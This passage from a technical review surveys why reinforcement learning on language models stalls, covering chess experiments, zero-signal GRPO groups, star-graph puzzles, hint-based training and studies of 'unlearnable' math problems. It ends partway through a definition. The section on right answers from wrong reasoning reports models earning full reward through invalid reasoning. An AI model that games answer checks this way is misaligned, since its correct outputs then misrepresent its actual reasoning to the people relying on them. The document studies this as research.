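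Even if the models knew little chess, they may have stopped improving for another reason. All six failed the first test completely, so it cannot show whether models that know more chess reach a higher plateau. In one comparison, Hwang and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B did better in reinforcement learning than the base version. They say that both versions have the same underlying knowledge. If so, something other than chess knowledge also affected the outcome.

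Model size may also have caused the plateau, since the largest model had only 8 billion parameters. The study compared different models but did not test whether adding chess knowledge to one of them would change its plateau.

### Adding chess knowledge before reinforcement learning

Two later projects added chess knowledge before reinforcement learning. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) fine-tuned the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B on up to 120 million tokens, mostly about chess, including the engine's best move in many positions and the sequences of play it rated best. They then applied a variant of GRPO to four chess tasks. In the main task, the model had to name a good move in UCI notation without a list of legal moves. Hwang's models had learned nothing useful without the list and had struggled with UCI notation.

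The table gives the results for their best model.

| Measure | Original model | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a legal move without a list | 8% | 54% | 98% |
| Picks the best of five moves (guessing gives 20%) | 19% | 31% | 62% |
| Answers factual questions about the board | 31.6% | 59.3% | 82.3% |
| Plays a trivial move | 6% | 2% | 22% |

Reinforcement learning produced most of the improvement in choosing moves, but only after SFT had given the model some initial ability. It also improved the answers to factual questions, such as whether a king is in check, although these questions were not among its four tasks. One of those tasks, listing a piece's legal moves, uses some of the same knowledge.

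Part of the rise to 98% may come from the model choosing safe moves. The last row covers trivial moves, such as nudging a pawn at the edge of the board or shuffling a king or rook, which are often legal. The model's legal moves still improved overall during reinforcement learning, with their average score rising from 0.58 to 0.83 on a scale where the worst legal move scores 0 and the best scores 1.

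The closest thing to a controlled test is a set of smaller runs by Dionisopoulos and colleagues, who kept the amount of training fixed and changed the fine-tuning data. After reinforcement learning, a model fine-tuned on chess answers written by another language model named a legal move 73% of the time and picked the best of five moves 34% of the time. A model fine-tuned on a mixture rich in engine moves reached 90% and 41%. What the model learned beforehand therefore affected how well it performed after reinforcement learning. But every run included some supervised fine-tuning on chess, so there is no result for the same reinforcement learning without it.

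The second project also suggests that 1,000 traces are too few to teach chess. In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used the Stockfish engine to find the winning line in each puzzle. They then had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, explain the line as if working out the solution. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on these explanations improved from near zero to 20.1% accuracy after 8,000 examples, 29.7% after 16,000 and 40.9% after 39,000, with no sign of levelling off.

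Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy from 40.9% to 48.1%. The gain was largest on beginner puzzles, where accuracy rose from 51% to 65%. Accuracy on expert puzzles fell from 26% to 22%, but with 100 puzzles at each level, the fall could be due to chance. These scores count only the first move of a puzzle, so they are not comparable with Hwang's 25–30%. Most of the improvement in this project came from imitation. Tang and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model by imitation, and it scored only 1.3 points higher than the smaller one, so in this range the training data mattered more than size.

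### QUEEN: expert play without reward-based training

In October 2026, *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) introduced a much stronger player, QUEEN. This 4-billion-parameter model names a move and explains it in ordinary language. It combines a general language model with an encoder, a Leela Chess Zero network that plays at a near-superhuman level by itself. Connecting layers give the language model access to the encoder's internal representation of the board.

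They first trained the connecting layers to answer questions about positions. The questions covered which pieces stood where, then which moves were legal, then both again after one to eight further moves. Accuracy was between 96% and 99.97% on all four types. Hwang's models scored 0.0% on a related task, but they had to reproduce an entire position from text, whereas QUEEN answered specific questions with help from the encoder.

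Next, the model imitated about 8,400 explanations by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, which brought its rating to 1782 Elo. It then went through seven rounds of the following procedure:

1. The model explains a position and suggests three promising moves. If Stockfish judges all three to be mistakes, the procedure replaces the worst with Stockfish's own choice.
2. The model explains the position that each move leads to. If it makes a mistake in one of them, the procedure starts again from that position.
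3. Another language model combines the three explanations into a new explanation of the original position.
4. Stockfish compares the new line of play with the model's earlier one. If the new line is worse, the procedure discards the explanation.
5. The model learns to imitate the explanations that remain.

QUEEN's rating rose to 2697, close to the 2730 that Bhaskar and colleagues give for the median grandmaster on Lichess. The rating fell from 2539 to 2434 after the fifth round before recovering, but each rating comes from only 32 games, so the fall may be noise.

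Bhaskar and colleagues also tested two versions that each lacked part of the added knowledge. One received the position in words instead of through the encoder but kept the training questions, and the other kept the encoder but skipped the questions. After imitating the GPT-5.6 Sol explanations, both versions had an estimated rating of 514, compared with 1782 for the complete model. On tactical puzzles, the complete model's first move avoided a serious mistake 73.9% of the time, compared with 9.7% without the encoder and 1.3% without the questions.

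These results support part of Hwang's explanation. A language model of similar size can play very well once it has access to expert chess knowledge, so small size alone does not explain why Hwang's models plateaued at a low level. The poor result without the encoder also suggests that practice with questions about the board, at least in the amount Bhaskar and colleagues used, is not enough to produce a strong player.

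It is less clear how much chess the language model itself learned, because the encoder was already an excellent player. Bhaskar and colleagues checked whether QUEEN merely repeats the encoder's choices, using positions with at least five moves of nearly equal quality. QUEEN disagreed with the encoder in 53.8% of these positions, but choosing a different move takes little independent skill when several are about equally good.

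QUEEN provides no direct evidence about the limits of reward-based training, because every update to the model came from imitation. Stockfish acted like a verifier by filtering which attempts the model learned from, but the procedure could also insert a strong move that the model had not suggested, which GRPO cannot do. QUEEN's progress therefore doesn't show whether GRPO would have kept improving the 1782-rated model or levelled off again.

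## Stalling when no attempt earns a reward

If every rollout for a problem fails, a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from that problem. This is why two Qwen models never learned to combine the string operations F and G, and it probably contributed to the collapse of the sparse-reward chess runs. The lower the model's success rate, the more often every rollout fails.

### The chance of a zero-signal group

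Suppose the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt and makes G independent attempts. All of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᴳ, and all of them succeed with probability pᴳ. Either way the rewards are identical, so the chance of a zero-signal group is

P(no signal) = (1 − p)ᴳ + pᴳ

The table gives this chance for groups of eight. The last column is the average number of groups the model must generate to get one with a success, which is 1 / (1 − (1 − p)ᴳ).

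| Success rate p | Chance of no signal | Groups until the first success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 43.0% | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 92.3% | 12.9 |
| 0.001 | 99.2% | 125.4 |

When p is small, the average wait for a success is close to 1/(Gp) groups, so a success rate ten times lower means a wait about ten times longer. An unlucky run can take longer than average. At p = 0.001, there is still a 37% chance of no success after 125 groups of eight. Larger groups are more likely to contain a success, but they don't reduce the average number of attempts needed, which is 1,000 at this success rate.

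A training run rarely visits one problem 125 times, so progress on a hard problem depends heavily on what the model learns from other problems.

The formula also assumes a single success rate, but real training sets mix easy and hard problems. If a model solves every problem 10% of the time, 43% of its groups give no signal. If it always solves a tenth of the problems and never solves the rest, its average success rate is the same, but no group gives any signal. *DRIFT* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula to decide which problems get full weight in training. It sets a limit on the chance of a zero-signal group and calculates the range of success rates that stays within that limit. With eight attempts and a limit of one half, the range is roughly 8% to 92%.

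The first success takes longest to arrive because each success makes similar answers more likely. If each one doubled p, a model starting at 0.001 would wait about 125 groups for the first success, 63 for the second and 31 for the third, so about half of the total wait would come before the first. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which hard problems go unsolved for many steps and then abruptly become solvable. A flat reward curve early in training is therefore ambiguous, and Verma notes that it is normal at that stage.

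A success rate of zero can also come from the training settings. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) reports that raising gpt-oss-120b's response limit from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens cut the share of hard problems from 33.1% to 10.6%. On many of the problems that were no longer hard, the model had been reaching the old limit before it finished its response. Developers should check for a response limit that is too low before concluding that a model lacks knowledge.

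### Star graphs: four methods that stay at zero

In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) studied the problem on a puzzle they chose partly because it requires no knowledge of the world. The puzzle uses a star graph, which has a central node with several branches. The prompt lists the connections and names the centre and the tip of one branch, and the model has to write the path between them. If node 4 is the centre and node 7 is the tip, the answer might be 4, 2, 7. The hard version has ten branches of ten nodes each. One way to solve it is to follow a branch to its end and, if it is the wrong one, go back and try another.

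The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never solved the hard version. A model that can copy out one branch without mistakes will pick the right branch by chance a tenth of the time, so it should have succeeded occasionally. The complete failure suggests that the model could not reliably follow ten connections in a row, which would mean it lacked a procedure rather than a fact.

None of the four training methods ever solved a test graph. Each ran for up to 1,000 iterations or 24 hours, and the two slowest later ran with a limit about five times as long.

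Dr. GRPO failed for the expected reason. With five rollouts per graph and no successes, every advantage was zero.

VinePPO is designed to reward the individual steps that help. It samples three completions from just before a step and three from just after, and the step's advantage is the difference between their success rates. But if all six completions fail, a good step gets an advantage of 0 − 0 = 0, the same as a bad one. These step-level rewards still depend on some completions succeeding, as right-or-wrong rewards do.

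Rewarding Progress makes the same comparison, but a second model, called the prover, writes the completions. The standard prover takes the best of four attempts by the base model, and it never succeeded either. Prakash and Buvanesh then tried provers that solved the hard graphs about 65% and 85% of the time. With these provers, steps had nonzero advantages about half the time or more, but accuracy stayed at zero and the responses often degenerated into repeated characters or words. They suspect that the provers were too different from the model being trained. A step that lets a capable prover finish may not help a model that can't finish from there.

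Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning rewards the model for getting at least one of N attempts right, which should encourage variety. Its formula gives failures more weight as the failure rate nears 100%. When almost every attempt fails, training pushes the model strongly away from what it wrote and hardly at all towards something better. Even on graphs with five branches of five nodes, which Dr. GRPO could learn, the output collapsed into repetition. A strong KL penalty prevented the collapse, but the model still didn't learn the hard task.

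Prakash and Buvanesh implemented some of these methods themselves because official code was unavailable. But programming errors probably don't explain the failures, since all four methods improved the model on an easier version of the task with three branches of three nodes, where the base model started at about 20%.

A judge that reads the written steps avoids VinePPO's difficulty because it can rank one failed attempt above another even when no completion succeeds. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), the base model failed all eight attempts on 823 of 5,584 training problems from MATH, and a judge could still rank such attempts. But on the problems that the base model mostly failed, training with the judge's reward worked less well than training with the answer key.

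### Which easier problems help

The model learned to solve the hard graphs when Prakash and Buvanesh made half of the training set easier, using graphs with five branches of five nodes. They left Dr. GRPO unchanged. The model earned some rewards on the easier graphs from the start, and what it learned carried over to the hard ones. A model trained only on the easier graphs reached about 65% on the hard graphs.

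Other easy graphs did not help. In one mixture, the easy graphs had two branches of five nodes each. The model learned to check two branches and then answer, which works when there are only two. In another, the easy graphs had five branches of two nodes each, so the model could find the answer by looking up a single connection and never learned to go back and try another branch.

In both cases, the training reward levelled off near 0.5 because the model solved the easy half of the data and none of the hard half. This split is not visible in the average reward, but plotting the reward separately for each kind of graph would show one curve near 1 and another at 0.

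It is hard to predict which easy problems will transfer, so Prakash and Buvanesh mixed all four kinds of graph in equal parts. The model learned every kind, and the training reward reached 1.0. They suggest that practice on suitable graphs gives the model larger units of behaviour, such as following a branch to its tip, so it no longer has to find a solution token by token. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also emphasises adjusting problems to a level where some rollouts succeed.

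The recipe comes from one small model and one puzzle. It also works only if the easier problems exercise the skill that the hard ones need, so training on small star graphs won't teach a model a fact it lacks, such as the Hungarian word for "bridge".

### Why more randomness does not help

In mathematics, adding easy problems can make stalling worse. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) collected problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all of 128 attempts, each up to 32,000 tokens long. In a separate evaluation on these problems, the same model succeeded in 0.57% of attempts. A problem with that success rate would go unsolved in 128 attempts almost half the time, so many of these problems were probably very hard for the model but not impossible.

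They first tried to make the model explore more. One method added a bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. Another raised the upper clipping limit, so that a rare success could raise the probability of its tokens further in one update. Both methods made the output much more random, but neither helped the model solve noticeably more problems than ordinary GRPO did.

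Random changes to individual tokens are more likely to spoil a line of reasoning than to produce a new one, partly because a solution consists of many choices that have to fit together. According to Qu and colleagues, looser clipping backfires because a single update on a rare success takes probability away from the tokens the model normally prefers but isn't enough to teach the new solution. The model becomes less sure of its old approach, and this uncertainty builds up over training.

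Rewarding the model for pass@k did not help either. If a problem's success rate is zero, so is its pass@k, so there is still nothing to reward. When attempts occasionally succeed, this objective encourages variety by giving incorrect attempts some credit, which narrows the gap in credit between right and wrong answers.

The next table shows how changing the training data instead affected scores on the hard problems, with no hints at test time.

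| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57% | 7.42% |
| 256 hard problems | 13.55% | 32.89% |
| Hard problems and 256 easy ones | 8.22% | 23.81% |
| Hard problems and about 1,000 easy ones | 2.24% | 25.12% |
| Hard problems, with and without hints | 15.50% | 42.53% |
| Hard problems, with and without hints, and about 1,000 easy ones | 13.98% | 36.42% |
| SFT on complete human solutions | 2.00% | 12.37% |

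Ordinary GRPO did fairly well when trained on the hard problems alone, which is further evidence that the model could sometimes solve them. Mixing in easy problems slowed its progress on the hard ones. Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference, in which training concentrates on problems that already earn rewards and progress on the others slows. In a test with one easy and one hard problem, an unrelated easy problem slowed learning on the hard one far more than a related one did.

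This may explain the difference from the star graphs. All the star graphs require much the same procedure, so practice on a suitable small one helps the model solve a large one, but two competition problems may have little in common beyond being mathematics.

### Showing the model part of a solution

Qu and colleagues got better results with hints. For each hard problem, they took a human solution and looked for the shortest opening section that let the base model finish correctly at least once. They then trained on equal numbers of problems with and without these hints. The model learned only to continue from the human text, not to imitate it, and the verifier scored the final answer as usual. The hints raised pass@16 from 32.89% to 42.53% and prevented most of the damage from adding easy problems.

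Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Context GRPO*, measured how much hints can change the success rate. On hard problems from MATH, a model succeeded in 9.1% of attempts without a hint and 79.0% with the complete reference solution in the prompt. At the lower rate, a group of eight attempts gives no signal 47% of the time. At the higher rate, this happens about 15% of the time, mostly because all eight attempts succeed.

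Those figures describe attempts made with hints, not the results of training. For their main experiment, Agrawal and colleagues chose 595 problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed in all 64 attempts. After training, 6.2% of the model's attempts at these problems succeeded without hints, compared with 1.0% after ordinary GRPO. It averaged 31.7% on three other sets of mathematics problems, compared with 27.8% after ordinary GRPO.

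The model can also write the hints itself. In *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026) show the model a reference solution during training and ask it to write a short plan without working through the details. The model then attempts the problem with the plan in the prompt. The method uses a hint only when every ordinary attempt has failed, and gives a stronger one if the attempts fail again. The best hints bring the success rate close to one half, because GRPO gains nothing from a hint that makes the problem trivial or one that doesn't help.

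With Llama-3.2-3B, self-hinting reduced the share of training problems that never produced a correct rollout from 40.2% under ordinary GRPO to 30.0%, and raised average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems from 21.9% to 23.9%. Qwen3-4B, a much stronger model, never solved only 1.3% of problems under ordinary GRPO, which left self-hinting little room to help, but accuracy still rose by 1.3 points. The full method took 2.3 times as long as GRPO when Liao and colleagues timed it on Qwen2.5-7B.

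In theory, hints can greatly shorten the time a model needs to learn a problem. Let p be the chance that an attempt without hints succeeds. Phan, Hegde and colleagues (2026) prove in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* that, in a simplified model, the learning time grows at least in proportion to 1/p without hints, but only in proportion to log(1/p) with them. If p fell from one in a thousand to one in a million, the learning time would grow a thousandfold without hints and roughly double with them. The proof assumes that a strong enough hint always gives the model a reasonable chance of success.

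### When a hint teaches and when the model depends on it

A model can learn to use hints without learning to solve problems. Phan and colleagues showed this in a simulation where each hard problem required four difficult decisions. A model that always saw the complete solution, including the answer, earned high rewards in training because it learned to copy the answer. Without the solution, it scored 1%, the same as guessing.

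One method shows the model a little more of the solution after each failed round and a little less after each successful one. It keeps a hinted response only if that response scores higher than every attempt without hints. The model then learns to produce the response from the original problem alone. In a simulation, this method reached 99.5% on new hard problems, while GRPO without hints stayed at 0.0%. It needed only about seven accepted responses per run because the same difficult decisions came up in many of the simulated problems, though real problems may share much less.

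Qu and colleagues tested why training with hints helps a model solve problems without them. Their usual instruction lets the model revisit the steps in the hint, and reasoning models often do. In a second version, they told the model to continue without repeating or mentioning anything from the hint. Training with this version led the model to solve more problems when it had hints, but fewer when it didn't. Their explanation is that a model that revisits the hinted steps also practises reasoning from points near the start of the problem, which it can reach by itself, whereas a model that always continues from the end of the hint learns only the later steps of a solution.

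Agrawal and colleagues try to measure dependence directly. For a response y to a problem x with hint h, they compare its probability without the hint to its probability with it:

w(y) = π(y|x) / π(y|x, h)

They use this ratio to adjust the update, computing it token by token in practice. One example is a proof that the dot product of two vectors is no larger than the product of their lengths. If the hint is only "consider ‖a − b‖² ≥ 0" and the model works out the rest, it might well have written the same proof unaided, so w is near 1 and the success keeps most of its weight in the update. When the model copies a hint that contains the entire proof, w is far below 1 and the success has little effect on the update.

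If the model succeeds with probability p without the hint and q with it, the adjustment w averages p/q over the hinted successes, because the hinted probabilities cancel, and (1 − p)/(1 − q) over the failures. For a problem with p = 0.091 and q = 0.790, an average success keeps about 12% of its credit, while an average failure counts more than four times as much as it would without the correction. As p approaches zero, so does the credit for success. The correction therefore limits how much the model can learn from hints, because a hinted success hardly changes the update if the model would practically never write that solution unaided.

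This correction seemed to matter more for smaller models. With 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, two other hint methods scored slightly or clearly below ordinary GRPO on average, while the corrected method scored above it, though each of those results comes from a single training run. POPE's method also scored above GRPO at both sizes, so hints without the correction don't always lower scores.

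Liao and colleagues got higher accuracy by keeping hints in the update calculation, which appears to conflict with Agrawal's finding. Average accuracy was 59.2% when they kept the hints, compared with 56.5% when they generated responses with hints but calculated the update as if the hints had been absent. The two findings may be compatible, because Liao and colleagues do not describe reweighting the responses by w, the step that makes Agrawal's update valid.

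Reward earned with hints depends on how much the hints reveal, so only testing the model's accuracy without them shows what it has learned.

### SciWorld: demonstrations before reward

Qu and colleagues acknowledge that hints may not be enough when a model lacks the knowledge a problem requires. A model can't build on a hint it doesn't understand. They suggest that it may then have to learn from the solution directly, even though SFT on complete human solutions did badly in their experiments.

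Reinforcement learning may stall this way on SciWorld, a text simulation of a science laboratory in which an agent has to choose tools and materials and carry out experiments with many stages. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's success rate stayed near zero even after extensive reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning the model on expert demonstrations, along with some of its own attempts at two other tasks, raised its success rate to 18.0%. A further 150 steps of reinforcement learning on SciWorld added 20.2 percentage points.

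A starting success rate of 18.0% is useful because, with eight attempts per group, about 80% of groups contain both successes and failures. Reinforcement learning then contributed more than the demonstrations had, but it could not get started without them.

A low starting score did not always lead to a stall, though. The same model also began near zero on WebShop, a simulated online store, but reached 34.4% after only 20 steps of reinforcement learning with no demonstrations. Presumably it bought the right item often enough for GRPO to reinforce those purchases.

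It is less certain that the model lacked knowledge in SciWorld. Liu and colleagues used demonstrations to get a usable starting point for a study of generalisation, and they did not test what the demonstrations taught. The model may have learned facts about laboratory work, the names of valid actions or the habit of following a long plan. A version of the model trained on WebShop succeeded in 3.1% of SciWorld attempts. If that rate applied to every task, more than a fifth of groups of eight attempts would have contained a success. The successes probably came from a few easy tasks, or something other than missing rewards also kept the model from improving.

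### Checking whether the signal has vanished

A flat accuracy curve does not prove that the rewards within groups have become identical. In the Stanford course project *Where RLOO Stops on Countdown*, Gupta trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the Countdown number puzzle using RLOO, a close relative of GRPO, with eight rollouts per puzzle. Gupta expected zero-signal groups to explain the stall and recorded them throughout the run.

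The share of groups whose answers were all wrong or all correct stayed at about 28% throughout training. At first, nearly all of these groups contained only wrong answers, but by the end most contained only correct ones. The gradient had not vanished. The share of rollouts that ran on without giving an answer rose from 2% to 26%. Eleven of the 50 test puzzles remained unsolved after five versions of the model each made 64 attempts per puzzle, and all 11 required multiplication or division.

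Even this measurement can mislead, because Gupta's reward gave 0.1 for a wrong answer in a readable format. As in the chess runs, a group with no correct answers could still produce an update that trained the model only on formatting. Counting the groups that contain both correct and incorrect answers, separately for each type of problem, would show whether the model was getting any signal about how to solve the puzzles that need multiplication.

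## Stalling when some attempts earn a reward

Training can stall for reasons other than a shortage of rewards. GRPO can learn from a group that contains both correct and incorrect answers, yet some problems stay mostly unsolved even though the model occasionally gets them right. In other runs, the model gets nearly all its training problems right within a few dozen steps, and its accuracy on new problems then stops improving.

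### Problems that stay unsolved despite correct rollouts

In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) studied hard problems, which a model initially solves in fewer than 10% of attempts. They call a hard problem unlearnable if the model solves it at least once during training but still succeeds in fewer than 10% of attempts after validation accuracy levels off. Hard problems on which the model does improve are learnable. Because 32 attempts per problem gave only a rough estimate of the final success rate, they trained each model three times and counted a problem as learnable or unlearnable only if it received the same label in all three runs.

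| Model | Training problems | Unlearnable | Learnable | No reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | MATH, levels 1–4 | 30.2% | 25.6% | 23.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | MATH, levels 3–5 | 21.9% | 31.6% | 37.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | DeepScaleR, a larger mathematics set | 16.7% | 14.2% | 47.2% |

The percentages are shares of the hard problems. The last column covers problems that earned no reward in at least one run. The remaining 9–22% changed category between runs. Of the problems that earned rewards and stayed in one category, 41–54% were unlearnable.

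A shortage of correct rollouts does not seem to fully explain why the model fails to learn these problems. Chen and colleagues tested this explanation by sampling 32 rollouts per problem and training on eight, always one correct and seven incorrect. When none of the new rollouts was correct, they reused an earlier correct one. Learnable problems improved more slowly than before, but the unlearnable ones still lagged behind them.

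Two stronger measures also produced no meaningful improvement on the unlearnable problems. One was training on those problems alone, with 64 rollouts each. The other was SFT on correct solutions by a larger Qwen model, which did improve performance on the learnable and easy problems. The SFT result is more surprising, because SFT does not depend on the model finding a solution itself. However, the SFT test was small, with 200 unlearnable problems and a model of 0.5 billion parameters.

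Clipping and the KL penalty do not appear to explain why some problems are unlearnable. Either could slow learning on a problem whose correct rollouts were unusually improbable, but the base model gave correct rollouts about the same probability on unlearnable problems as on others. Clipping also affected all the categories of problem at similar rates, and neither raising the upper clipping limit nor removing the KL penalty narrowed the gap.

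Correct and incorrect rollouts often share steps, so their updates might also cancel out and cause stalling. Chen and colleagues found little evidence for this explanation. As training went on, the two sets of updates came to oppose each other on the learnable problems but not on the unlearnable ones.

### Gradient similarity

They then compared the updates that different problems produce. The gradient for a problem is a list with one number for each of the model's parameters. Each number gives the direction and relative size of the adjustment that would make the model's correct answers to that problem more likely. Cosine similarity measures how far two gradients, g and h, point the same way:

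cos(g, h) = (g · h) / (‖g‖ ‖h‖)

A similarity of 1 means the two gradients point in the same direction, 0 means they are perpendicular, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. In a model with only two parameters, the gradients (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, so a small step that helps with one problem helps almost as much with the other. The gradients (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0, so a small step that helps with one problem neither helps nor harms the other.

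For 100 problems in each category, Chen and colleagues drew 1,000 rollouts per problem from the base model, kept the correct ones and averaged their gradients. To save computation, they calculated gradients for a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. The easy problems had very similar gradients, with similarity values above 0.7 for Qwen2.5-0.5B. The unlearnable problems' gradients resembled neither those of the other categories nor one another, and their similarity to the rest was still low after 50 steps of training.

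This would explain the slow progress. Practicing on other problems helps a model with most hard problems, as the star graphs showed, but the model learns to solve a problem with an unusual gradient mainly from that problem's few correct rollouts.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Those few correct rollouts often contain poor reasoning. One problem is to find the volume of the region where |x + y + z| + |x + y − z| ≤ 8 and none of x, y and z is negative. The left-hand side equals twice the larger of x + y and z, so both x + y and z are at most 4. The region is therefore a prism with a triangular base of area 8 and a height of 4, and its volume is 32.

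The model also answered 32, and the rollout earned the full reward. But the model described the region as a flat square with corners at points such as (0, −8, 0), which the problem rules out because y can't be negative. It then said the square's area was 256 and divided by eight to get a volume.

In another problem, a babysitter earns $1 for the first hour, $2 for the second and so on up to $6, and then starts again at $1. In 39 hours, the babysitter earns $21 for each of six full cycles and $6 for the last three hours, or $132 in total. The model added up the first eight hours incorrectly, added two invented amounts to reach $44, and multiplied by three to get $132.

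Chen and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to score the reasoning, from 0 to 5, in rollouts that reached the correct answer. Reasoning on the unlearnable problems scored lowest before training. The gap then widened because reasoning improved on the learnable problems but stayed poor on the unlearnable ones.

GPT-5-mini's scores may be too generous. *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) tested three leading language models as judges of reasoning and found that all of them overrated its completeness, even when much of it was missing. That bias does not by itself explain why one category scored lower than another.

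The examples also bear out Qu's warning that guessable answers inflate measured support. The model sometimes reaches the right answer to an unlearnable problem, but it may almost never do so with a sound solution. Rewarding the volume rollout reinforces steps that reached the right answer by coincidence.

### Similar problems, subproblems and mid-training

A model that lacks a method might learn it by practicing on related problems. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5 write five similar problems for each unlearnable one, as well as subproblems whose answers lead to the original's answer. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro check the new problems, then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on these and the unlearnable ones together.

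The model learned the subproblems faster than it had learned the original learnable problems, but learning the subproblems hardly helped it solve the unlearnable ones. The slight gains came after 60 steps, when pass@1 on the validation problems had long levelled off and pass@16 was falling, so the model was probably memorising. This looks like the composition gap that Qu describes, in which a model can solve the parts of a problem but not the whole.

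The similar problems did not help much either. One original problem is to find the positive integer x for which x(x + 1)(x + 2)(x + 3) + 1 = 379², and one variant replaces 379 with 991. The left-hand side is always (x² + 3x + 1)², so anyone who sees this can solve every version. Yet the similarity between the gradients of the original and its variants was only 0.30, which suggests that problems that look almost identical to a person can still require quite different changes to the model.

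Training the model on the easy and learnable problems first and adding the unlearnable ones later did not improve its performance on the unlearnable ones, and validation accuracy fell.

Mid-training was the only intervention associated with higher gradient similarity. The OctoThinker models are versions of Llama-3.2-3B that other researchers had mid-trained on 20 billion tokens to prepare them for reinforcement learning. On difficult MATH problems, the gradients of both versions tested were more similar to those of the wider training set than the original Llama's were. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the problem is how the base model represents these problems, and that earlier training can correct it. But they measured only gradients for the OctoThinker models, so the comparison does not show that mid-training would make fewer problems unlearnable.

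### Slow to learn, or unlearnable?

Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, repeated the Qwen2.5-0.5B experiment with five training runs and found the label "unlearnable" too strong. In their main run, the average reward on the 156 published unlearnable problems rose by 4.2 percentage points per 100 steps, compared with 11.2 points for the learnable problems and 38.0 for the easy ones. In direct tests, the success rate on the unlearnable problems had risen by 12 to 13 points after 120 steps in every run, which puts the group's average above the 10% threshold that defines the group. They limited responses to 1,024 tokens, compared with 5,120 in the original study, so the exact rates may not carry over.

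Which problems count as unlearnable also depends on the rule for dropping unrewarded ones. Starting from 292 hard problems, Chakma and colleagues got 74 unlearnable ones with the published rule, which drops any problem that went unrewarded in even one of their five runs. They got 228 when they dropped only the problems that went unrewarded in all five. The published rule removed 218 problems for lack of reward, but the model later solved 116 of them at least once in 128 attempts.

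Much of the instability in the list of hard problems comes from testing each problem too few times. Two tests of the same saved model, each with 32 attempts per problem, produced lists with an overlap of 0.80 (the number of problems on both lists divided by the number on either). Lists from separately trained models overlapped only slightly less, at 0.75. Reaching an overlap of 0.90 would take an estimated 242 attempts per problem.

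Having few correct rollouts also affects the gradient evidence. In the sample, a typical unlearnable problem had eight correct rollouts and a typical easy one had 65, so the average gradient was much noisier for the unlearnable problem, and noise makes gradients look less alike. If the noise in one rollout's gradient has ten times the squared length of the true gradient, averaging over n rollouts reduces that ratio to 10/n. The measured similarity between two problems with n correct rollouts each is then about 1/(1 + 10/n) of its true value. This fraction is 44% when n is 8 and 87% when n is 65, so two categories with the same true similarity would appear to differ by about a factor of two.

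Chakma and colleagues corrected for this by using 11 correct rollouts for every problem. The easy problems were 2.33 times as similar to one another as the unlearnable ones before the correction, and 1.54 times as similar after it. Only 28 of the 71 unlearnable problems in the sample had enough correct rollouts to be included. These were presumably the easier ones, so the corrected ratio may not hold for the rest.

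Having fewer useful groups, meaning groups with mixed rewards, explains some of the slow progress, but probably not all of it. Each unlearnable problem produced an average of 2.14 such groups per run, compared with 3.13 for each learnable problem. If progress were proportional to the number of useful groups, unlearnable problems would improve about two thirds as fast as learnable ones, but they improved only about one third as fast. Some unlearnable problems had as many useful groups as the average learnable problem and still improved slowly. Chakma and colleagues leave the cause open. They had not saved the training rollouts, so they could not check whether poor reasoning was the cause.

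Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, offer an explanation close to Chen's. They argue that reinforcement learning mostly reuses internal features the base model already has, so problems that those features represent badly improve slowly. To support this, they approximated several published models by a straight-line extrapolation from their base models. The approximation was very close for four models trained with reinforcement learning (a KL divergence of 0.04 to 0.13 from the real model), but not for two trained with SFT (12.7 and 17.9). The SFT runs may have changed the models more, so the contrast does not prove that reinforcement learning can't build new features.

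They also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct only on hard problems. The training reward barely rose, but pass@128 on a set of olympiad problems increased from 68.8% to 69.9%, whereas training on the full dataset reduced it to 67.9%. These differences are small. In a longer run, the model solved a growing number of problems that the base model had never solved, but forgot easier ones. Chen and colleagues similarly report in a footnote that the reward on some unlearnable problems rose sharply in long runs as validation accuracy fell. Whether a problem counts as unlearnable therefore depends partly on when training stops and how much forgetting the developer will accept.

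### When the training reward saturates early

A reward curve can also flatten near its maximum, because most groups then contain only correct rollouts and provide no signal. This is a problem only if the model has by then learned the answers instead of a general method.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested which of these happens by training Qwen and Llama models on as few as eight problems. For each model, the researchers chose problems that it solved between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts, so every problem could provide a signal from the start. With eight problems, each of the 496 updates used every problem eight times, with eight rollouts each time.

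They define the saturation step as the first step at which the average training reward reaches 99% of the highest value in the run:

t_sat = the first t for which r̄ₜ ≥ 0.99 × r̄_max

The pre-saturation gain is the improvement in test accuracy up to that point:

Δ_sat = M(t_sat) − M(0)

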